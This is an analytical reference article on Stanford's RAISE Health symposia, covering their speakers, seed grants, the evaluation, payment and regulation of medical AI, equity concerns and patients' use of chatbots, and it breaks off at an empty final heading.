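# The Stanford RAISE Health symposia on responsible AI in medicine

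## How the symposium series works, who speaks and what it publishes

RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is a Stanford University initiative on the use of artificial intelligence in medical research, teaching and patient care. Stanford Medicine and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) run it together. Stanford Medicine comprises the university's medical school and its adult and children's hospitals, while Stanford HAI brings together researchers from across the university to work on AI. The initiative's main public event is a half-day symposium, held every year since 2024, that anyone can watch online.

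Stanford HAI (2023) announced RAISE Health on 14 June 2023. Its leaders were Lloyd Minor, dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford HAI. They promised that RAISE Health would set up a "go-to platform" for responsible AI in medicine, define a structured framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and regularly bring together experts and decision makers from different fields. The platform was to become a repository of standards, tools, models, data, research and best practices from Stanford and elsewhere. To explain the urgency, the institute cited a Pew survey in which most Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider used AI.

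Much of the discussion at the symposia concerns generative AI, which learns from examples to produce new text, images or molecular sequences. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models, which are generative AI systems that learn from text to predict how it continues. These models write an answer by predicting one short piece at a time. Hospitals have long used simpler algorithms, for instance to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight or kidney function. As Minor pointed out in the *Fireside Chat with Nate Gross and Lloyd Minor* (2026), these older algorithms always give the same response to the same data, and a person can follow them step by step. A large language model can give a somewhat different answer to a similar question, and the clinician cannot trace every step that led to it.

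### The three editions

Most published accounts of the symposia come from Stanford's communications office, where Hanae Armitage wrote the main report on each edition. These accounts cover highlights that Stanford, as the host, selected. The dates and times below (all Pacific) come from the event notices by Armitage (2024), Stanford Medicine (2025) and Stanford University's *RAISE Health Symposium* (2026).

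| Edition | Date and time | Format | Main speakers | Session topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 May, 8:30 am–1:00 pm | In person, public livestream | Lloyd Minor and Fei-Fei Li (Stanford); Jesse Ehrenfeld (American Medical Association); Peter Lee (Microsoft Research) | First principles; research; implementation; vulnerable populations; public-private partnerships |
| 2025 | 2 June, 8:15 am–12:30 pm | In person, public livestream | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), keynote; Lloyd Minor and James Landay (Stanford) | The past year's advances; patients in AI design; training the workforce; life sciences; AI-driven threats to health; seed grant projects |
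| 2026 | 2 June, 8:45 am–12:15 pm | In person, livestream | Robert Wachter (University of California, San Francisco); Nate Gross (OpenAI); Sue Sheridan (Patients for Patient Safety US); David Relman (Stanford) | The state of AI in biomedicine; patients' own use of AI; how clinicians and AI work together |

The first symposium drew "nearly 4,000" attendees, according to Stanford University's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI's role in medicine*. That figure does not separate in-person from online attendees, but most were probably online, since this was a half-day event on a campus. *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI* (Armitage, 2025) gives only "thousands" for a whole week of events in 2025. These figures don't show whether the symposium's own audience has grown.

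According to the online video listing *fireside chat with nhs clinical ai lead*, the 2024 programme had five panels of 32 to 37 minutes each and two half-hour conversations. One conversation was with the president of the American Medical Association, the largest body representing US doctors, and the other was with a clinical AI lead from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Stanford had scheduled four and a half hours for the event, and the recordings, including the opening and closing remarks, total about four hours and eighteen minutes, so nearly all of it is public.

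The 2025 timetable was tighter, with half an hour for the keynote conversation with Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, half an hour for each of five panels, and a total of forty minutes, in two slots, for research projects that RAISE Health had funded. The panels on training health care workers and on the year's advances had four people each, which left each person about seven minutes. That is enough time to state a position or report a study's main figure, but hardly enough to set out the evidence, so the factual claims made at the symposia have to be judged by the studies behind them.

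Stanford advertised two speakers in advance for 2026, Wachter and Gross. Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and Gross is vice president of health at OpenAI. Sheridan, who leads a patient safety organisation, spoke just before Gross. Minor, the host, then interviewed Gross for 31 minutes. The interview was friendly and included no audience questions. In the AI-made transcript, *Fireside Chat with Nate Gross and Lloyd Minor*, Minor mentions that the two had discussed one of the topics a few days earlier and praises how Gross had put it then.

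### Stanford Health AI Week

In 2024, the Stanford Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) held its own symposium the day after the RAISE Health Symposium, and Stanford invited people to attend both. By 2025 the two had become part of Stanford Health AI Week, which ran from 2 to 6 June under the RAISE Health name. The week's six events were the RAISE Health Symposium, AIMI's general and pediatric symposia, a symposium on medical education, a leadership summit of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, a non-profit that writes guidance for AI in health care), and a closed-door policy workshop at Stanford HAI.

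The week grew to eight events in 2026, when it ran from 1 to 5 June. Stanford Medicine kept RAISE Health, medical education and the two AIMI symposia, and added events on mental health, life sciences, academic-industry collaboration and translational research (turning laboratory findings into treatments). The CHAI summit and the policy workshop, the two events most directly about governance, were no longer on the schedule.

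This growth makes it easy to misattribute quotes to the symposium, because Stanford now publishes one set of highlights for the whole week and only a minority come from RAISE Health. In Armitage's report on 2025, five of the sixteen highlights carry the RAISE Health label. In Stanford University's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week*, the report on 2026, only Sheridan's account of a diagnosis and Wachter's criticism of human review as a safeguard come from RAISE Health. Some of the most quotable material comes from other events. In an audience vote at the medical education symposium, support for AI note-taking in doctors' training fell from 69% to 54% after a debate. A talk about a "virtual biotech company" with tens of thousands of AI agents came from the life sciences event, which began on the afternoon of the same day as RAISE Health.

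The same caution applies to recordings made around the week. In the 2026 podcast *Live from Stanford Health AI Week*, Lungren and Norden interviewed Sheridan along with the chief executive of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Sheridan spoke at the RAISE Health Symposium, but the podcast isn't evidence that the other guests did.

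### Who speaks

Most of the speakers come from Stanford. Stanford University named seventeen people who spoke at the 2024 symposium, eleven of whom held Stanford posts. A twelfth, the Harvard epidemiologist Michelle Williams, was a visiting professor at Stanford at the time. For 2025, the published report and its photo captions name twelve speakers, eight of them from Stanford. One of the eight, Landay, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford HAI, appeared with Minor as the initiative's co-lead. Li had that role in 2024, and Stanford Medicine still lists Minor and Li as executive sponsors on the initiative's home page.

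A few speakers have come from other universities and hospitals, including Wachter, Williams and Lisa Lehmann, director of bioethics at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Others have come from professional and advisory bodies. Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, spoke in 2024, and Kimberly Lomis, the association's vice president for medical education innovations, spoke in 2025. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine, which advises on health policy, spoke in 2024.

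The report on the first symposium names no one from a patient organisation, although several speakers urged the audience to put patients first. In 2025 Andrea Downing, co-founder of the patient advocacy group The Light Collective, joined the panel on patients and AI design, and in 2026 Sheridan had her own slot.

No serving US government official appears in the accounts of any of the three editions. The closest was the NHS clinical AI lead in 2024, who worked for a public health service but had no part in governing American medicine. Armitage listed government among the sectors present during the 2025 week, so officials may have attended other events or sat in the audience. Their absence from the accounts is a noticeable gap for a series that discusses regulation every year. As far as the record shows, the speakers who discuss what regulators should do are people whom those regulators oversee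 or advise, or people who study them.

People from technology companies have spoken at the symposia from the start, and since 2025 they have had some of the most prominent speaking slots. The 2024 speakers included Michael Howell, chief clinical officer at Google, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, and Jessica Mega, a Stanford cardiologist who co-founded Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Horvitz gave the 2025 keynote, and Gross was one of the two advertised speakers in 2026.

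An employee speaking at a symposium does not show that the employer paid for the event or chose its topics. Companies hold data about how people use their products that nobody else has, which is a good reason to invite them. Stanford Medicine listed no sponsors in its 2025 programme. Stanford AIMI (2026) has a sponsorship section for its own events in the week, but that is not evidence of how RAISE Health handles sponsorship.

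One business tie is on record, however. In the *Fireside Chat with Nate Gross and Lloyd Minor*, Gross mentioned in passing that Stanford's children's hospital has deployed ChatGPT. That hospital is part of Stanford Medicine, so Minor was interviewing a guest whose company, OpenAI, supplied Minor's own organisation. Gross closed by advising the audience to get to know a single AI tool in depth and hoped that it would be one of OpenAI's, while granting that there were other good ones. Gross's statements may still be true, but they are a supplier's statements about its own product, and a symposium of this kind is a poor place to check them.

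### What RAISE Health publishes

Stanford posts recordings of the sessions online, along with short highlights videos. Anyone can sign up for a monthly newsletter on the responsible use of AI in health.

RAISE Health also pays for research, on a small scale. It set up a seed grant programme in 2024, and on 18 March 2025 Armitage (2025), in *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced*, reported five awards of up to $100,000 each, or $500,000 in all. The winners presented their projects at the symposium that June. All the investigators listed in Stanford Medicine's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* work at Stanford, and the projects are fairly different from one another:

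- Sneha Jain, in cardiovascular medicine, leads work on an AI tool that finds calcium in the heart's arteries, an early sign of heart disease, on chest scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared the tool. The team will test it on people having lung cancer screening, study the legal and ethical questions, and build a clinic programme to treat those it flags.
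- Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Lu Tian are building a new comorbidity index, a score that sums up how a patient's several illnesses together affect the outlook. The most common index dates from 1987 and leaves out mental illness, substance abuse and social conditions.
- Jeff Hancock, in communication, studies trust in medical AI among marginalised and multilingual communities. The plan is to interview 120 Black, Latino and Asian American participants, and then to develop a questionnaire with three groups of 1,300 Spanish and Mandarin speakers.
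- Nigam Shah leads CuraBench, a system that generates artificial but realistic patient cases, so that a hospital can test an AI tool on material that resembles its own patients.
- Curtis Langlotz, who directs AIMI, leads the design of a curriculum in the use of AI for everyone from medical students to practising clinicians.

These descriptions cover the teams' aims, not their results. Jain's project is the closest to patients because its team set out to study what it takes to get a clinic to use an already cleared product. The team notes that the FDA has approved or cleared over 1,000 health AI algorithms, but only a handful have successfully reached patients. Langlotz, Sanmi Koyejo and Jonathan Chen, all investigators on funded projects, also sat on symposium panels in 2025. A further call, Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* (2026), opened on 2 November 2026 and offers five one-year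 grants on the same terms, with applications due by 19 January 2027.

There is also a summary report on the first event. Stanford Medicine says it covers both the panels and the "working group discussions." The listed recordings include none of the working groups, so the report may be the only public record of what participants said in them.

RAISE Health has kept its 2023 promise to bring people together regularly, with three symposia in three years and a growing week of events around them. The promised platform exists in a modest form, as a home page with recordings, news and a newsletter. It is useful, but falls some way short of the repository of standards, tools, models and data that Stanford HAI announced.

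The framework is the least documented part of the initiative. Three years on, Stanford Medicine still lists "defining a structured framework" among the initiative's areas of focus, and no finished framework appears among the outputs it advertises. The closest thing in print is the set of criteria that Armitage gave for the seed grants. "Responsible" there means transparent, fair and accountable systems that protect privacy and limit bias, "safe" means systems that perform consistently under the conditions in which people will use them, and "equitable" means uses that respect human rights and benefit everyone. These criteria don't specify which tests a hospital should run before it starts using a tool. By contrast, a separate symposium with the same acronym, Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare*, met in Maine in October 2023 with fewer than 150 invited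 participants and published its guiding principles in two medical journals four months later.

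## Testing, paying for and regulating medical AI

A hospital considering an AI tool needs more specific guidance than RAISE Health's general criteria. Stanford University reported that at the 2024 symposium, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association reduced the decision to four questions: whether the tool works, whether it works in that particular hospital, who will pay, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

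### Does it work?

US companies generally need authorisation from the FDA to sell software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools. But clearance doesn't guarantee that a tool has been thoroughly tested. Sneha Jain, who leads one of the RAISE Health seed grant projects, reviewed the problem with Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, and others in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites one study which found that developers had tested most cleared devices only retrospectively, on old records, and often hadn't reported how many patients or sites they used. It also cites a study that found no clinical validation for almost half of the authorised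 tools. The FDA also doesn't assess whether a tool is worth its price or fits the way a clinic works.

Hospitals can buy other software, such as billing programs, that no federal agency has reviewed. In Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023), two Stanford ethics fellows, Carole Federico and Artem Trotsyuk, called for tighter FDA rules that would make developers disclose where their training data came from and whether it represents the patients concerned. They also wanted checks to continue after approval, because further training on new data can make a safe model unsafe or biased.

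For large language models, hospitals depend mostly on published studies. At the 2025 symposium, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo described the weaknesses of these studies. Armitage (2025) reports in *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics* that only 5% of health care AI studies used real patient data, and that 95% of evaluations focused on accuracy while 16% assessed bias or fairness.

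The figures match those in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in the medical journal *JAMA*. Koyejo is one of its authors, as are Shah, Michael Pfeffer and Lisa Lehmann, who all spoke at the 2024 symposium. The team searched two databases for studies from January 2022 to 19 February 2024 that tested a language model on a health care task, and kept 519. Human reviewers, assisted by GPT-4, then sorted each study by the data it used, the task and what it measured.

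About 26 of the 519 studies used real patient data. The rest relied on exam questions, invented cases or expert-written questions. The most common task was testing medical knowledge (44.5% of studies), for instance with licensing exam questions. Only four studies looked at clinical note-taking and one at billing codes, although hospitals have a lot of this paperwork and were already buying AI to do it.

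The review supports Koyejo's point, with some limits:

- It covered only language models, and left out studies that combined text with images. "Health care AI studies" is therefore too broad a description. The imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list was outside the review.
- The reviewers worked from titles and abstracts, and opened the methods section only when they disagreed. They could have missed a fairness check that a paper mentioned only in its main text, so 16% may be somewhat low.
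- One study could count towards both the 95% and the 16%.
- The search ended more than fifteen months before Koyejo spoke, in a field that was growing very quickly.

A later and much larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real patient data. Some of the rise from the earlier review's 5% may come from differences in how the two teams classified studies. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool and researchers then follow what happens. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. The models beat humans in a third of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the results depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how well trained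 the humans were.

Reviews of single specialties had similar results. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies, of which 24% used real patient data and 94% measured accuracy. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* found that only one study in forty compared a model's fairness across patient groups. Real data has become more common, but fairness testing is still rare, at least in pediatrics.

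Stanford researchers have responded by building better tests. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares judging a model by its exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. It presents MedHELM, a set of benchmarks for everyday medical work such as writing notes and answering patients. MedAgentBench tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks such as looking up a result or placing an order in a simulated patient record system. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the best model completed about 70% of the tasks, but newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

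In October 2026 Stanford HAI published "Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do", in which Shah and Jonathan Chen look back on three years of building progressively harder and more realistic benchmarks. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that benchmarks should assess an agent's clinical reasoning, the safety of its steps and its use of resources, as well as its final output. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis after ordering five needless scans would get full marks on a test that checks only the answer. Hospitals still need trials, because even a very good benchmark can't show whether patients end up healthier.

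### Does it work in my institution?

A tool that works well in one hospital can be useless in another. In ARUP's *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*, the outline of a talk, Shah attributes the benefit of a model that prioritises patients to the combination of the model's performance, the staff's capacity to act on its output, and the good or harm done by the resulting treatment. Suppose a model correctly flags fifty patients a day who are about to get worse, but the nurses have time to see only ten. The hospital then gets perhaps a fifth of the benefit it would get if they could see all fifty, and none if there is no useful treatment for those ten.

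Stanford Health Care therefore runs its own assessment, which Shah describes in *Creating Fair, Useful, Reliable and Models in Healthcare*. The team writes down the need, reviews ethical concerns, makes a business case, defines the exact use, and estimates the tool's utility and the workload it will create. Much of this happens before anyone works on the model. CuraBench, Shah's seed grant project, should make one part of the assessment easier.

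Testing of this kind is expensive. Shah told the 2024 audience that doing the science properly for one model takes about ten years. Shah estimated that if each of 123 residency and fellowship programmes (which train doctors in a specialty) tested and deployed one model with that rigour at every site, using current ways of working, the total cost would be $138 billion.

For a single model, that comes to about $1.1 billion per programme, or $112 million a year for ten years. The total is three times all US spending on health information technology, which Jain and colleagues put at roughly $46 billion. Stanford University published no breakdown, so it is unclear how many sites Shah counted, whether the sum includes clinical trials, or how much of it pays for staff time.

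Without those assumptions, nobody can tell whether Shah's estimate is reasonable. One US health system spent $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. At that price, $1.1 billion would pay for about 5,100 such projects, so Shah clearly had something much more demanding in mind than a single installation.

If the estimate is ten times too high, each model would still cost over $110 million, and Shah's conclusion that "we can't afford it" would hold. If it is a hundred times too high, the cost falls to about $11 million per model over ten years, which a large research hospital might well be able to afford for a few important tools. The figure works best as an illustration of why hospitals can't each repeat the full scientific process for every model, and it shouldn't be used in a budget or policy paper as the cost of testing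 medical AI.

### Partnerships and assurance laboratories

As a remedy, Shah argued that universities and companies should share the work, because the skills for rigour and the skills for scale are in different places. In Stanford Medicine's *Medicine's AI boom*, Shah also spoke of combining the best ideas that some 600 US health systems are trying out.

At the same symposium, Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine proposed that government would bring public credibility, academic medical centres would bring legitimacy, and companies would supply technical expertise and computing time. This explains why the partners might want to work together, but two of the three contributions are forms of reputation, and no partner is responsible for checking the others. The Academy's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) does assign that responsibility. Researchers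 provide independent assessment, and patient safety experts and accrediting bodies act as independent auditors, while health systems adapt tools to local conditions and federal agencies use their funding and regulatory powers.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) was one of the two partnerships that speakers named as examples to follow. Its members include hospitals, patient advocates and large AI developers such as Microsoft and Google. In June 2024, six weeks after the first RAISE Health symposium, CHAI published a draft guide to good practice (CHAI, 2024). The guide included checklists that independent reviewers could use to judge a tool from its first design to its routine use, and CHAI wanted the reviewers to publish the results. Shah, who had argued for partnership on stage, is a co-founder and board member of CHAI.

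The more ambitious idea was a national network of assurance laboratories. Shah, CHAI's chief executive Brian Anderson and others, including two federal officials, had proposed it in *JAMA* in December 2023. A developer would send its model to a laboratory with access to varied patient data. The laboratory would test the model, including on different groups of patients, and report the results. Many hospitals could then rely on one set of tests instead of each running its own.

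Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the organisations best placed to run such laboratories are big academic centres and technology companies, many of which build or sell medical AI themselves. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress pressed the FDA about this, worried that CHAI's members would certify their own products and those of their competitors. Another worry is that testing fees and paperwork are a minor expense for a large company but a serious one for a start-up, so the network could protect the companies that helped design it from competition.

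CHAI answered the first objection with draft certification rules, published in October 2024, that would make laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps a buyer discount a suspicious result but doesn't remove the conflict. As for cost, Jain and colleagues see the laboratories as a first stage, to be followed by shared software that lets hospitals run the tests themselves. Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records, has taken a first step in this direction with code from two academic groups. Shared software seems the better answer because it leaves less power with any one tester and small hospitals could use it too.

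Neither version removes the need for local evaluation. Jain and colleagues, including Shah, accept that only a local evaluation can show how a tool performs within a particular hospital's way of working. A laboratory could do a lot to answer Ehrenfeld's first question, but the hospital would still have to answer the second.

### Who pays?

A tool can pass every test and still have no obvious buyer. Jain and colleagues sort the ways of charging for medical AI by whether the buyer pays for technology or for medical care, and by whether the price depends on use or on results:

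| Price depends on | Paid for as technology | Paid for as medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI note-taking, with a licence for each user | AI screening for diabetic eye disease, with a fee for each test |
| Results | Billing software, with a share of the extra revenue | An algorithm that guides care after a hospital stay, with a share of the savings |

Each way of paying for medical AI has a drawback. A licence for note-taking software adds an expense but brings in no direct revenue. A fee for each test brings in revenue, but it raises insurers' costs and rewards unnecessary screening. A supplier that earns a share of extra billing has a reason to make patients look sicker in their records than they are. If it earns a share of the savings instead, it gains when patients get less care.

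Few medical AI tools have earned much from insurance so far. When the FDA listed just over 500 AI devices, only two, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years. Private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much for the eye test as the federal programmes did, which suggests that its value is not settled.

Shah explained the hospital's side of the problem on the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024) by distinguishing efficiency from productivity. If a doctor spends an hour every evening answering patients' messages and an AI tool takes over all of it, the doctor gains an hour, but the patients get the same answers as before and no additional patient gets care. The hospital also has to pay for the tool. It may recover some of the money if happier doctors are less likely to quit, but those savings are much harder to budget for.

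Stanford's own trial of AI-drafted replies to patients fits this description. At the 2024 symposium Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information officer, said that the clinicians who helped to develop the tool found that it lightened their workload. Shah told the podcast that the workload had not changed much but the clinicians felt supported. A published study of the trial, which Bedi and colleagues cite, found that clinicians used the drafts 20% of the time on average and their burnout scores fell, but they saved no time. Lower burnout may be worth paying for, but a hospital that bought the tool to see more patients would be disappointed.

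Insurers have a more direct financial motive, because an algorithm that helps them refuse care can pay for itself. Jain and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that could be adjusted to produce more denials, with a promised saving of $3 for every $1 spent. Stanford HAI's closed-door policy workshop, held separately in the same week as the 2025 RAISE Health Symposium, was also about AI in insurance coverage decisions. Armitage reported only that participants discussed gaps in current regulation, new forms of governance, what keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who reviews the AI's output) means in health care, and how to balance better care against cost. Armitage did not name the participants or report any recommendations.

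### Who is liable?

Stanford's report on the 2024 symposium includes Ehrenfeld's question about liability but no answer to it. In a US malpractice case, the court generally asks whether the clinician met the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor can fall short of that standard by following a bad recommendation from an AI tool and, as good tools become common, might also fall short by ignoring them.

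A hospital can settle part of the question of liability in advance through its contract with the supplier. The National Academy of Medicine notes that clinicians who buy AI tools, or influence the purchase, may be able to negotiate terms on liability for harmful output. This works best for large buyers, and a small rural clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

Voluntary guidance could also matter in court. At CHAI's 2025 summit, Anderson described plans to work with medical specialty societies on AI workflows and spoke of building out "what the standard of care looks like" in a future with AI. If courts treated those workflows as normal good practice, CHAI would have considerable influence over who pays for mistakes, even though no regulator had given it that role.

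### Federal policy since the 2023 executive order

The second partnership that speakers cited as a model in 2024 was President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Biden signed it in October 2023. Among other things, it required the health department to develop a strategy for assuring the quality of health AI before and after it reaches the market. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight months after the symposium. The FDA's authority over medical devices comes from laws that Congress passed, so companies still need its authorisation for many products.

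Federal policy has since moved towards lighter rules. In December 2025 the health department's technology office proposed to drop its requirement for "model cards", in which developers of certified health record software describe how their AI tools were built and tested. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians, widening the range of products it does not intend to regulate as devices. CHAI also lost official favour. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said publicly that the coalition did not speak for the administration.

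Many of the experts who speak at Stanford want stronger oversight. Handler (2025) describes a report from a *JAMA* summit of more than sixty experts, including Shah and two Stanford colleagues, that called for this to ensure that AI tools are tested, transparent and equitable. For now, hospitals have to do more of the checking themselves. Stanford has a data science team for this, but most hospitals have nothing comparable, and those hospitals would have gained the most from shared laboratories.

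## Equity, patient involvement and patients who consult chatbots

A hospital can test an AI tool carefully and still miss that it works badly for some patients. Speakers at the 2024 symposium described several ways this can happen, and each needs a different remedy.

### How a model comes to treat groups unequally

Stanford University reported that Natalie Pageler, a Stanford professor of pediatrics, told the audience that cancer datasets often leave out pregnant people. A model trained on such a dataset has few or no examples of cancer during pregnancy, so it applies patterns learned from other patients. Pageler said this worsens an existing gap in care.

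Researchers still exclude pregnant people from some studies. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment, but excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a known mental health disorder or sexually transmitted infection. Safety or privacy may have justified this, but a maternity clinic can't tell from the results whether the tool would suit its patients.

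An invented example shows how easily a developer can overlook a small group. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 950 patients from a large group and 50 from a small one. The model is right for 912 of the 950 (96%) but only 30 of the 50 (60%), which gives it a high overall accuracy of 94.2%. Even if it were wrong about all 50, its overall accuracy would be 91.2%. The hospital would see the problem only if it looked at each group separately, and with just 50 patients in the small group, the model's true accuracy for that group could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%. According to Koyejo's figures, few evaluations check for this.

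Even data that include everyone can omit important facts about them. Several panellists said researchers often overlook social determinants of health, such as income, education and neighbourhood. Suppose two patients leave hospital with the same diagnosis and test results, but one lives alone, two hours from a pharmacy. A model that uses only their medical records will estimate the same risk of readmission for both, which is probably too low for the patient who lives alone. The epidemiologist Michelle Williams argued that reducing health disparities requires good data on people's behaviour and their social and physical surroundings. The comorbidity index that RAISE Health is funding is a step in this direction.

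David Magnus, a Stanford professor of pediatrics and medicine, warned that AI systems can learn from unequal health outcomes and then reinforce them. Better data would not solve this problem. For example, patients from a poor district may have done worse after an operation because they couldn't take time off work for follow-up visits. A model trained on accurate records will correctly predict that the next patient from that district will do worse too. If surgeons use the prediction to decide who would benefit most from the operation, they will operate on fewer people from the district, and the gap in outcomes will grow. The gap may shrink if the hospital instead uses the prediction to decide who gets a visiting nurse. Testing the model alone therefore won't show whether it will do harm or good, because that depends on the decision it informs.

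Magnus called AI "a mirror that reflects the society that we're in" and hoped that seeing the reflection would prompt people to improve things. Other panellists went further and agreed that AI would provide new ways to find and combat bias, whether in human decisions or in AI itself. Stanford University's account gives no examples.

The claim is easier to support for bias in AI, because researchers can present a chatbot with the same illness many times and change only who the patient is. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) reported 384 trials in which simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of heart pain, consulted the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. Older and wealthier patients received more intensive care. That wasn't necessarily better care, because 92% of the consultations included unnecessary laboratory tests and 58% inappropriate drugs.

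It would take more to show that AI can expose bias in human decisions. A model might show that doctors refer one group to specialists less often, but the groups may differ in how ill they are. Reviewers who don't know each patient's group would have to confirm from the records that medical need was the same. The hospital would then have to change its practice and show that the difference in referrals had narrowed.

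### What the speakers proposed

A 2024 panel that included the Stanford bioethicist Mildred Cho, Michael Howell of Google and Lisa Lehmann said developers should disclose where their training data came from, what they originally intended the algorithm to do, and whether it will keep learning from future patients' data. A hospital could then see, for example, that a cancer model had no pregnant patients in its training data, and avoid using it for them. Disclosure only helps buyers who know what to look for and have alternatives. It also depends on developers' cooperation, and the federal proposal to drop model cards would remove one of the rules requiring disclosure.

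Danton Char, a Stanford anesthesiologist, wanted to catch ethical problems earlier. This is hard because people need to know enough about a technology to foresee its problems but must act before the problems spread. Char's method is to list everyone the technology could affect and note how each of them would want the ethical questions answered. For Stanford's AI-drafted replies to patients, the list would include the doctors, the patients who write to them, the nurses who sort the messages, and the patients who don't use online messaging. The exercise takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't settle what to do when the people on the list disagree, and whoever writes the list can still forget someone.

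Patients could correct the list themselves if they had a say in the work. At the 2025 symposium, Andrea Downing of The Light Collective argued that they often only appear to have one. Armitage reported that Downing called it "performative" to put patients on a working committee that has no connection to their community's needs and priorities. Downing said many patients want to be colleagues, co-lead research projects, or sit on the boards that govern them, and are not interested in focus groups or gift cards.

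These roles differ in power. A committee member can comment on a tool that others have already decided to build, while a joint leader helps to choose the research question and a board member can vote to stop the project. By that standard, RAISE Health still falls short. None of the investigators listed for its first five grants joined from an outside patient organisation. Jeff Hancock's interviews on trust in AI are useful research, but they do not make the interviewees partners in Downing's sense.

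### Sue Sheridan's diagnosis

Many patients already use AI on their own. At the 2026 symposium, Sue Sheridan described using it in an emergency.

In 2024 Sheridan developed a facial droop. In *AI on AI*, Wu, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, adds that it affected the right side of her face and came with a fierce headache. An emergency doctor advised "benign neglect", meaning doing nothing. Sheridan then described her symptoms and some recent dental work to ChatGPT. Its suggestions included Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, and according to Stanford University the response emphasised a 72-hour window for treatment. A doctor at a second emergency department confirmed the diagnosis and gave her steroids and antivirals. Wu writes that the presumed cause was shingles, perhaps triggered by the dental work, and that Sheridan recovered quickly. Stanford University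 says, more cautiously, that prompt treatment limited permanent paralysis.

The 72-hour window comes from Sheridan's account. Lloyd Minor repeated it soon afterwards in the *Fireside Chat with Nate Gross and Lloyd Minor*. He mentioned steroids and possibly antivirals as the treatment but did not cite a clinical guideline.

The chatbot seems to have helped Sheridan because its answer sent her back to a doctor who could examine and treat her. She was also unusually well placed to use it, as an experienced patient safety advocate who was willing to challenge a doctor and able to reach another hospital. The MDLinx article *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* reports on one man's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges the opposite. Neither story shows how often chatbots help or mislead patients.

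More broadly, Sheridan argued that millions of people can't see a clinician in time and already use AI "at the speed of desperation", especially in rural, underinsured or mistrustful communities.

### How many people ask ChatGPT about their health

Nate Gross supported this argument with OpenAI's own figures. About 230 million people a week, a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users, ask it about health, and about 40 million do so each day. Gross said that a disproportionate share of the daily questions comes after clinic hours and from rural areas, and that this share grows with the distance people would have to drive for care.

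OpenAI had published similar figures five months earlier in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). They show that use is very widespread, but the total includes much more than people deciding whether to see a doctor. For example, nearly 2 million messages a week are about health insurance.

The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. The other 15 hours make up 62.5% of the day, so 70% is only slightly more than an even spread around the clock would produce. If OpenAI also counted weekends as outside clinic hours, an even spread would give 73%. People sleep for much of the night, though, so an even spread over waking hours would give a lower figure. A comparison with other ChatGPT conversations would show whether health questions are especially common outside clinic hours,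 but OpenAI doesn't give one.

There is less evidence for the claim about rural use. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It doesn't say how many people live in these places or how many messages a similar number of city residents send, so the figure can't show that rural use is disproportionate. The figure also conflicts with OpenAI's own table of messages by state, which adds up to about 555,000 for a whole month, so one of the two is probably mislabelled.

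### Do chatbots help people make medical decisions?

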